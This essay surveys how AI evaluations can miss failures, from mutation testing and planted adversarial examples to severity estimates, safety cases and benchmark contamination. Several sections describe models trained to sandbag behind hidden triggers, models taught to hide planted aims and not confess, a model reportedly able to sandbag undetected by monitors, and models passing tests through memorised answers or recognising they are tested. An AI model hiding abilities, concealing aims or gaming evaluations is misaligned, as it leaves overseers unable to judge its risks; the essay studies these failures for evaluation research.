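Software engineers have long done this and call it mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, each with one small change, and run their tests on every copy. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the usual terms: each altered copy is a "mutant", a test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and the share of mutants killed measures the quality of the tests.

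Suppose a program adds by the school method and carries one if a column total is above nine. The table shows what three mutants of it would output.

| Mutant | 23 + 34 | 27 + 34 | 15 + 15 | 14 + 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never carries | 57 | 51 (wrong) | 20 (wrong) | 29 |
| Carries if the total is above ten | 57 | 61 | 20 (wrong) | 29 |
| Carries if the total is above eight | 57 | 61 | 30 | 39 (wrong) |

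A tester who tried only the first two sums would kill one of the three mutants and learn that the tests miss mistakes about exactly when to carry. Adding the other two sums kills all three.

Mutation testing assumes that tests sensitive enough to catch small planted errors will also catch real ones, which may be more complicated. DeMillo and colleagues called this the coupling effect in 1978. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) reviews good evidence that the assumption holds for ordinary software. In several Java projects, test suites that killed more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, and researchers at Google found that tests written to kill mutants caught real bugs in the company's products.

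Most of a neural network's behaviour comes from training, so changing a line of code is not enough. *DeepMutation* (2018) therefore describes three places to plant a fault: the training data (by mislabelling some examples), the training program (by leaving out a layer) and the finished network (by shuffling some of its parameters). The same program can also produce a slightly different network each time it runs, which complicates the comparison. Ahmed and colleagues trained each version five times and recorded how often each test input exposed the fault.

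Researchers collected 86 real bugs with known fixes, planted faults in the fixed versions, and measured how often an input that exposed a planted fault also exposed the real bug. For the best kinds of planted fault, this was typically about 60% of the time. Faults planted before training matched the real bug best in 56 of the 86 cases, with ties counted in their favour, and faults planted in already trained networks in the other 30. Real mistakes in training data were harder to imitate than mistakes in the program. *TensorMutation* (2026) reports that 54 of 67 real program faults include a type that its planted faults imitate, but two faults of the same type may not be equally easy to find.

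A figure of 60% can be enough, because severity requires the whole test to catch both faults, and different inputs may catch them. If 50 test pictures expose a planted fault and 60% of them also expose the real one, 30 pictures reveal the real fault. However, Ahmed and colleagues kept only bugs that visibly changed a network's behaviour, so their results are a poor guide to failures that occur once in a million inputs.

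### Planting an adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes the binarization test, which plants an adversarial example for an image classifier and checks whether an attack can find it. If the attack can't, it is too weak for its failure to be much evidence that the classifier is robust.

Most classifiers have many layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a last layer that turns the features into a label. Suppose the attack may change each pixel value in a picture by at most ε. The test for one picture goes as follows.

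1. Make a set of copies with random changes well inside the limit, and at least one copy with a random change that just reaches it.
2. Run the picture and all the copies through the original classifier as far as its last layer, and record their features.
3. Train a new last layer to answer "inner" for the picture and the slightly changed copies, and "outer" for the copies at the limit. If it cannot get all of them right, skip this picture.
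4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the unaltered picture. An "outer" copy is within the limit and has a different label, so an adversarial example certainly exists.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack tried. If they succeed as often as the attack does, the planted example was too easy to find.

An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the pictures. The new classifier keeps nearly all of the original, so a defence that merely hides the gradient will usually still hide it. An attack that doesn't work when the gradient is hidden will then fail the test.

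Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, eleven of which other researchers had already broken. They broke the remaining two themselves. Eleven of the 13 evaluations failed the test. In one of them, the attack found the planted example for only 4% of pictures because a programming mistake let part of the network change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the mistake and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less.

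Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, the attack tried to move the classifier away from the label it had given rather than from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not reveal this flaw because its new classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

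The flaws in those 13 evaluations occurred naturally, so they also provide a rare estimate of how well a method of this kind detects unplanted failures. The method detected 11 of the 13, or 85%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 98%. This estimate may be too high, since researchers had already exposed most of the flaws.

An attack's score on the test is harder to interpret, because the tester decides how difficult the planted examples are. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random changes. An attack that never gets a high score is probably too weak to support a robustness claim. An attack that scores 95% on planted examples may find fewer than 95% of natural ones. Four of the attacks that broke a defence scored below 95%, but the adversarial examples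 they found were real.

### From a detection rate to a severity

Suppose testers examine 20 models, each with one planted failure, and find 18 of the failures, for an estimated detection rate of 90%. If the 20 trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the testers would find 18 or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, they would find 18 or fewer about as rarely.

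The same testers now examine a new model and find nothing. The claim is that the model has no failure of the planted kind. If it had one, they would have found it with a probability equal to their detection rate, so

SEV(no failure of the planted kind) = detection rate ≈ 0.90, with a lower limit of about 0.68.

A cautious evaluator would rely on the lower limit of 68%. Even if the test had caught all 20 planted failures, the lower limit would be only 83%. Planting more failures narrows the interval, so a test that catches 90 out of 100 has an interval from 82% to 95%.

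Suppose someone thought before the test that a model had a 10% chance of having such a failure. After a clean result, they should lower that to about 1% if the test's detection rate is 90%, or about 3% if it is 68%, provided false alarms are rare.

Testers can also have a high average detection rate but often miss one kind of failure. Suppose the 20 planted failures were of four kinds, with five of each, and the testers found all 15 of the first three kinds but only three of the fourth. Their severity against the fourth kind is then about 0.60, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.95 because there were only five trials. An evaluator who reports 0.90 for all four kinds would mislead a customer who worries about the fourth.

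The batch should include some models without planted failures. A tester who reports a failure in every model will score 20 out of 20 on the planted failures, but those reports carry no information about which models have failures.

### Hidden abilities

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used planted failures to measure the power of elicitation, on which claims that a model lacks an ability depend. They trained a language model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. When the model failed a task without the password, they could supply it to check whether the model had the ability, which nobody can know for certain when an ordinary model fails.

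They then tried to recover the ability by training the model further without the password. A single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on programming and mathematics problems, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred correct answers. Solutions written by a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many were used.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training the locked model without any good solutions, by rewarding it when it answered correctly. This often worked, but a locked model that imitated a model very bad at mathematics produced too few correct answers to learn from.

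These experimenters knew that there was something to find. An evaluator usually does not know whether there is, and has to avoid wrongly accusing a model of sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. The UK's AI Security Institute and two partners studied this harder problem in a game between two teams, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025).

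One team made five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five odd habits to confuse a second team of testers. The testers had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then 80 more in which they could train them. The table gives the testers' confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
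| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest small model with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

Two of the five models, Oak and Cedar, were sandbagging. In the first phase, the testers caught Oak but suspected all three honest models, and wrote that Cedar was the only model they would deploy. Cedar had learned to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. In the second phase, they caught Cedar and cleared Maple, one of the honest models, but lost confidence about Oak and still suspected the other two honest models. Their correct verdicts rose from one out of five to two.

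Oak's "password" was a formatting detail. Oak performed well if the description of its tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The testers ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises, but Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have exposed it. A single correct demonstration of the right task restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

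Taylor and colleagues warn that they can't estimate a detection rate from only one team of testers and ten models, five of which came from an easier practice game. But their results show that a determined adversary can make a model that skilled testers would approve.

### Hidden aims

People are too slow and expensive to test hundreds of models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the investigator instead. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of a Llama model, including constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in four ways, combining two training methods with two methods of teaching the model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

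The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and each time made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Average success rates for the four planting methods ranged from 22% to 51%. The researchers planted the same 14 behaviours with each method, so the difference came from the method.

The best tool had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, from many different openings suggested by a second language model. It raised the overall success rate from 36% with ordinary conversation to 58%, and reached 87% on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a normal model.

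Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which three out of four human teams found a hidden aim in a language model. The 95% confidence interval for that detection rate runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams tested the same model, so the result gives little indication of how teams would do on another.

### Are natural failures as easy to find?

These detection rates are for planted failures. An evaluator who uses 0.90 as the severity against natural failures has to assume that they are as easy to find as planted ones. If testers find natural failures half as often, the severity is 0.45. Against an undetectable backdoor, the severity falls to roughly the rate of false alarms. People can only plant failures they have thought of, so the problem of the unlisted alternative applies here too.

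Several experiments suggest that planted failures are too easy to find. To plant a behaviour, researchers usually fine-tune a finished model, training it a little more on examples that are all about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this leaves traces in the model's internal activity even when it reads text about other things. The researchers gave a model 10,000 unrelated pieces of web text before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in its activity over the first few tokens. In a model with planted false beliefs about baking, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". An automated investigator given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only converse with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.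 Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted each of three behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in a small language model in seven ways, keeping the behaviour about equally strong across the versions. (The field calls a model with a planted behaviour a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice.) Tools that read the model's internal activity revealed the behaviour much more easily in some versions than in others, and the ranking of the planting methods changed with the behaviour and the tool.

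The most realistic way to plant a behaviour was to alter the data in one of the model's original training stages instead of fine-tuning the model separately, and this often made the behaviour harder to find. Behaviours were even harder to find when a model had learned them by imitating another model.

Greenblatt and colleagues found a similar difference in a toy experiment with very small networks that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Networks that had the password lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that acquired it through fine-tuning. They add that a hidden ability that arises naturally may depend on context in a more complicated way than a password-locked one does, and may be less prominent than one just trained into the model.

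Other evidence suggests that planted failures can be too hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that planting can damage a model. Some models that had learned a hidden rule for buying cars had been trained on one-word answers, and they gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. Asking these models for their reasons fails because of the damage, but it might work on a model that learned the same rule naturally.

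They also examined 19 of the models that Szablewski and colleagues had released. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A set of damaged models would therefore make this tool seem weaker than it is. The sandbaggers in the AI Security Institute's game may also have been unusually hard to catch because their makers trained them directly to underperform. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might write out its reasoning where testers could read it.

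No single correction factor can allow for errors in both directions. Missing a planted failure in a healthy model shows that the testers' method can miss failures of that kind, but finding one is evidence about natural failures only to the extent that the planting was realistic. In a safety test, the risk of overestimating the detection rate matters more than the risk of underestimating it, and the experiments with more realistic planting give good reason to take it seriously.

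### Partial remedies

An evaluator can plant the same failures by several methods and report the lowest detection rate. For the automated investigator, the reported rate would be 22% instead of 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on models made in many ways, because nobody knows which method best approximates the difficulty of a future model.

Evaluators can also check models with planted failures for other damage. Wang, Bau and Wallace compare each one with the original model on general knowledge, conversation and the naturalness of its reasoning and internal activity. To repair damage, they take a weighted average of the two models' parameters, which keeps some of the planted behaviour while bringing the model closer to the original.

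People who plant a failure know where to look for it, so an independent team should do the testing, without knowing how many models are clean. Several teams will probably think of more kinds of failure to plant than one team would.

Two teams of testers can also learn something from natural failures, without planting any. Suppose that they search the same model separately. Team A finds 12 failures and team B finds ten, of which eight are the same. Team A has found eight of B's ten, so its detection rate is about 80%, and its 12 failures are about 80% of the total. The estimated total is

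N ≈ (A's finds × B's finds) / finds in common = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together the teams have found 14, so about one remains. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. Neither is likely, for the same reason that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose the model has 30 failures, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each team will find 11 failures, with 8.3 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 15, half the true number. If both teams use the same tools, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be even lower. The result is therefore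 safer to treat as a minimum.

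## Whether a failed search shows that a capability is absent

A claim that a model cannot do something is harder to test severely than a detection rate, because it covers every form of elicitation within a budget rather than one way of testing. Suppose testers spend a week trying to get a model to break into a practice computer, and it fails every time. The model may lack the ability, or it may have needed a better prompt, a debugging tool, a hundred more attempts or some training on similar exercises. If any of these would have worked within the budget, the claim is false, and a week spent on other prompts had little chance of showing that.

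The second dispute is about what a developer may conclude from a failed search. One view is that a developer can release the model if a thorough search, with a margin for error, finds nothing. The other is that too much always remains untried, so a developer should take precautions as soon as it can't rule the capability out. The leading companies have taken both positions, sometimes about the same model.

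### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in a test and the best performance anyone could get from it within the budget. Experimenters can't measure the whole gap because nobody knows the best achievable performance, but they can measure how much a particular change improves the model's performance.

Refusals are the simplest case of a model failing to show a capability it has. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) gave four models questions about weapons-related chemistry that were innocent enough to get past safety filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70% to 75% correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A tester who tried only the dangerous requests might have concluded that o1 knew much less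 chemistry than GPT-4o. Bowen and colleagues therefore want companies to test models before adding safeguards as well as after. A claim that a model lacks a capability is about the model before safeguards are added.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 48.44% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals. For some of its hardest biology tests, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version of the model, which should refuse far less. It scored 0.45 on one test, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary version, and 0.35 on another, compared with 0.40. Refusals were probably not the main reason for the low scores on those two tests.

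Tools can make a larger difference. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a software-repair benchmark and uses public comparisons to estimate how much of that performance would remain without various aids. The estimates are 53% without the scaffold (the software that lets a model work through a task in steps), 69% without tools, and 90% without extended reasoning. However, each comparison also switches to a different model, so some of the estimated loss comes from using a weaker model. Small losses also add up. If nine aspects of a test each reduce performance by 10%, and the losses are independent, the model shows only 0.9^9 ≈ 39% of what it can do. In practice the losses may not be independent, because one aid can partly make up for the lack of another.

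Repeated attempts help most when the user can recognise a success. If a model succeeds on 10% of independent attempts, it has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts and 65% in ten. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked and throw away the failures, so one success may be enough. OpenAI applies this principle to ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, by giving full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts fully succeeds. Someone who asks for medical advice and can't tell good answers from bad ones gains much less from asking ten times.

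The gain from further training is the hardest to bound. Researchers measured it in experiments with password-locked models, but only for abilities they had hidden themselves.

### How an inability argument works

Developers of dangerous machinery have long had to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case for an AI model. The case rests on an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

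*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for cyberattacks. In its example threat, a model helps a technical non-expert attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. This can't be tested safely on a real power grid, so the evaluators use proxy tasks, safe exercises that should require the same skills. Here the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The evaluators measure how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model, then check that the model's help does not raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level. The table sets out the steps.

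| Step | Assumption | How a danger could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| List the threats and test the easiest ones | The list covers the serious known attacks, and monitoring after release will catch new kinds | Some methods of attack are secret, and new ones may do harm before anyone responds |
| Choose proxy tasks | A model that fails the exercises would also fail to help with a real attack | Commercial pressure leads evaluators to choose exercises the model does badly, or separate exercises miss how skills combine |
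| Set a threshold score | The score separates helpful models from unhelpful ones | Volunteers in a study are less determined than real attackers |
| Choose the test set-up | It covers the ways attackers would use the model | A skilled attacker builds an agent that works better than anything the evaluators tried |
| Elicit the model's best performance | The evaluators come close to what an attacker could get | Others keep better techniques secret, a state has better training data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

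Testing the easiest threats saves work. If a model can't help with the least sophisticated attack that would do serious harm, it probably can't help with harder ones. But this holds only if the attacks that are easier for people are also easier for the model.

The test exposes a dangerous model only if every step works. Against the alternative that the model is dangerous, the severity is therefore the product of five probabilities, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have worked:

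severity = Pr(threat listed) × Pr(tasks suitable) × Pr(threshold low enough) × Pr(set-up suitable) × Pr(elicitation good enough).

If each probability is 0.9, the severity is only 0.59. If the elicitation instead has an even chance of drawing out the ability, the severity falls to 0.33. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Testers can estimate the last probability by planting hidden abilities, but to estimate the first they must make a judgement about threats that nobody has listed. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false and leave probabilities to later work. They think uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

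Their main protection against weak elicitation is a safety margin. Suppose an apprentice solves 50% of the exercises, and the developer sets the limit for the model at 25%. A model that scores 20% passes, and better elicitation would have to multiply its score by 2.5 to reach the apprentice's level. The inability claim then depends on the narrower claim that nobody within the budget will improve the score 2.5-fold. If the evaluators had used neither a scaffold nor tools, the gains that Gringras and Salahshoor estimate would multiply to about 2.7, which exceeds the margin.

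One of the template's assumptions has weakened since 2024, when Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. OpenAI reports that Astra could sandbag undetected by its monitors when researchers pushed it to. This is not evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted, but a developer can no longer assume that its best models are incapable of it.

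### Showing absence and failing to rule out presence

OpenAI calls its highest level of dangerous capability Critical. In cybersecurity, a model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. It can also do so by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

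On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It was still testing the model but paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI still called the evidence "preliminary" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level.

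By then, the evidence included successes. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. These results prove that Astra can compromise some hardened systems. They don't quite prove that it meets the definition, which requires "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to use judgement. But it had much less to infer than a developer who concludes from failed attempts that a model lacks a capability.

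For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI's evidence about Astra consists of low scores on four prediction tasks that serve as proxies for designing dangerous organisms. The system card compares these scores with "indicative thresholds". Scores are not comparable between tasks.

| What the model had to predict | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 | Not given |
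| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

OpenAI argues that the second task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably has limited ability at the dangerous task too. This is plausible, but a model might help with a design without making accurate predictions, for example by proposing many candidates for a laboratory to try. OpenAI also says that the thresholds are preliminary and were difficult to set. For three of them, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Nobody can yet calculate how often a model with the Critical ability would score below the thresholds.

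A fifth test, which OpenAI is retiring, shows why low scores need checking. Models had to identify which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. Astra scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. When a generally stronger model does worse than its predecessor, one should suspect a problem with the test or the elicitation before concluding that the newer model lacks the ability.

Anthropic has also used both kinds of argument. In 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that called for them, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). It now distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In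 July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, it reached the same judgement about the more restricted Claude Mythos 5.1, though "with some uncertainty". In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that the September judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

The choice of rule matters most when the tests are weak. If a developer may release a model because its tests found no danger, weak tests make release easier. If it must instead take precautions until it has ruled the danger out, weak tests keep those precautions in place, which gives it a reason to build better tests. This is a strong argument for the second rule where a mistake could be catastrophic.

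Taken literally, however, the second rule would apply to every model forever, because no search is complete. Precautions also have drawbacks. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. A workable rule has to specify how severe a test must be to rule out a capability, and developers should set that standard before seeing the results. "Some uncertainty" about CB-2 might be acceptable under one standard and call for further precautions under another.

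### A laboratory trial with a null result

Measuring how much a model helps people is a more direct test of danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned each participant access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models, which ran without safety classifiers. The graders did not know which group each sample came from.

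The main outcome in Hong and colleagues' trial was finishing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference wasn't significant, but the trial was too small for that alone to show that the models didn't help.

Consider the claim that the models raise the completion rate by less than 5 percentage points. The observed gain was −1.4 points, so any higher gain would have been less favourable to the claim. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, a gain of exactly 5 points makes the rate with models 11.6%. The binomial distributions for the two groups then give

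SEV(gain below 5 points) = Pr(observed gain above −1.4 points, if the true rates are 6.6% and 11.6%) ≈ 0.90.

By the same method, the claim that the models give no gain has a severity of 0.61, and the claim that the gain is below 10 points has a severity of 0.98. These results depend somewhat on the true rate without models, which is uncertain. If that rate were 12%, as experts and experienced forecasters had predicted, the claim that the gain is below 5 points would have a severity of about 0.85.

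Hong and colleagues describe their trial as underpowered. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if the models doubled the odds of success, and a gain of 5 points is slightly less than a doubling. This low power is compatible with a severity of 0.90, because power is the probability of getting any significant result, while severity depends on the result observed. The group with models did slightly worse, which is far short of a significant gain. A reader who knew only that the difference was "not significant" would have to rely on the 36%.

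The 0.90 comes from only nine people who finished, and other results of the trial are less reassuring. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. For that task, the claim of a gain below 5 points has a severity of only 0.14. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a Bayesian analysis and estimated that models multiply the chance of finishing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A gain of 5 points would multiply it by 1.76, which is well inside that interval. The researchers chose the main outcome in advance, so they didn't pick it for its reassuring result, but a cautious evaluator would trust the 0.90 less after seeing the other results.

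The 5-point limit is also debatable. If only 6.6% of novices can do something dangerous unaided, a gain of 5 percentage points would increase their number by about three-quarters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures the gain as a ratio and recommends planning a study around the smallest ratio that would be a safety concern, giving fivefold as an example. It also recommends that researchers who find no significant difference run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude gains above a stated limit. The usual standard for exclusion is a severity of 0.95. By that standard, the trial narrowly fails to exclude a gain of 5 points but easily excludes a fivefold gain, with a severity above 0.999.

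These figures apply only to the models the participants used and the way they used them. Most of the trial took place with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in August. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial provides no severe test of whether a 2026 model, or a more skilful user, would do much better.

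### How inability claims go out of date

The UK's AI Security Institute has a practice range on which a full attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average. Claude Mythos Preview later completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts leave its success rate uncertain, with a 95% interval from 7% to 65%, but one success would have been enough to refute the claim that no model can finish the attack. Mythos Preview's successes don't affect the claim that Opus 4.6 can't finish it.

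The average of 16 steps already suggested that the model might be able to finish. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first mistake, a model with that average would finish about 22% of the time. Later steps may well be harder, so the true chance could be much lower. Still, an evaluator who records how far a model gets will usually notice an emerging ability sooner than one who records only whether it finishes.

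Readers often miss the difference between a claim about one model and a claim about AI. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. In the median paper, the tested models were 10.45 points behind the best available at the time of testing, on an index of general capability where GPT-5 scores 150. That gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. Around half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on.

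The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers don't report when they tested their models, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. They also point out that a gap doesn't make a paper's findings wrong, because a newer model might have failed the same test. Testing an older model is a bigger problem for negative findings than for positive ones. If an older model could pass an exam, its successors probably can too, but an older model's failure is weak evidence about them.

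Human trials are especially slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest bridging the delay with a formula that predicts the gain from a new model's benchmark scores:

predicted gain = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …,

where earlier trials determine the weights β. A new trial would be necessary only as a spot check or when the prediction exceeded a set limit. The idea would save a great deal of time, but each model tested on people supplies only one data point, and a formula fitted to a few old models would have to extrapolate to stronger ones.

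Evaluators also have less time to search. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days with a model before its release instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection with capped usage. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts. Testers who make 200 attempts have a 98% chance of seeing a success, but with 50 attempts the chance is only 64%. Finding nothing in 50 attempts is therefore much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

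Harder tests are expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity benchmark made of serious unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark with 20 of them could cost up to $2 million. Outside testers also depend on developers for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, and he thinks this explains the short testing periods and limited access.

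Some evaluators want to start testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could do harm before release, during training or internal tests. Earlier testing would give outsiders more time, but a model still in training keeps changing. A failed search in March would support the claim that the March version lacks the capability, and testers would have to repeat at least part of the search on the released version.

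## Whether a test still counts when the model has seen it, recognises it or cheats

A search for a capability can fail even though the model has it. An evaluator can also credit a model with a capability it lacks, because the model passed the test in some other way. It may have seen the answers in training, found them on the test computer, or answered arithmetic problems by matching cue words. In a test of conduct, a model may recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts.

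The third dispute is whether a test still counts when the model has seen it, recognises it or cheats. In 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a leading programming benchmark because models had seen its problems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested. By contrast, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached some answers on a benchmark in unintended ways, Anthropic corrected the score and kept it.

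Whether a correction is enough depends on how easily a model could pass without the capability. Let α be the probability that such a model passes by luck, and r the probability that it passes by another route. Then

severity = 1 − [r + (1 − r)α] = (1 − r)(1 − α).

If α = 0.05 and there is no other route (r = 0), the severity is 0.95. If r = 0.3, it falls to about 0.67. Adding questions can make α as small as the evaluator likes, but the severity can never exceed 1 − r.

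A test also loses severity when the model has seen only some of the questions. If a model scores 90 out of 100 on new questions, the claim that its true success rate is above 0.80 has a severity of 0.99. If the model had memorised 50 of the answers, it would need to answer only 40 of the other 50 questions correctly to score 90. With a true rate of 0.80, it would do so 58% of the time, so the severity falls to 0.42.

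### Problems that models had seen

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI dropped, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a problem report and the code from before the fix. It writes a change and passes if the changed code passes tests that the model has not seen. Since the projects are public, a model's training data may include the human programmers' fix.

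OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific details of the solution, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The other seven had various flaws.

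A programmer who solved every problem in the benchmark except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so little room remained for honest improvement.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which was not explicitly specified in the problem statement. The model's reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. A correct answer to a problem like this is better evidence of memory than of skill.

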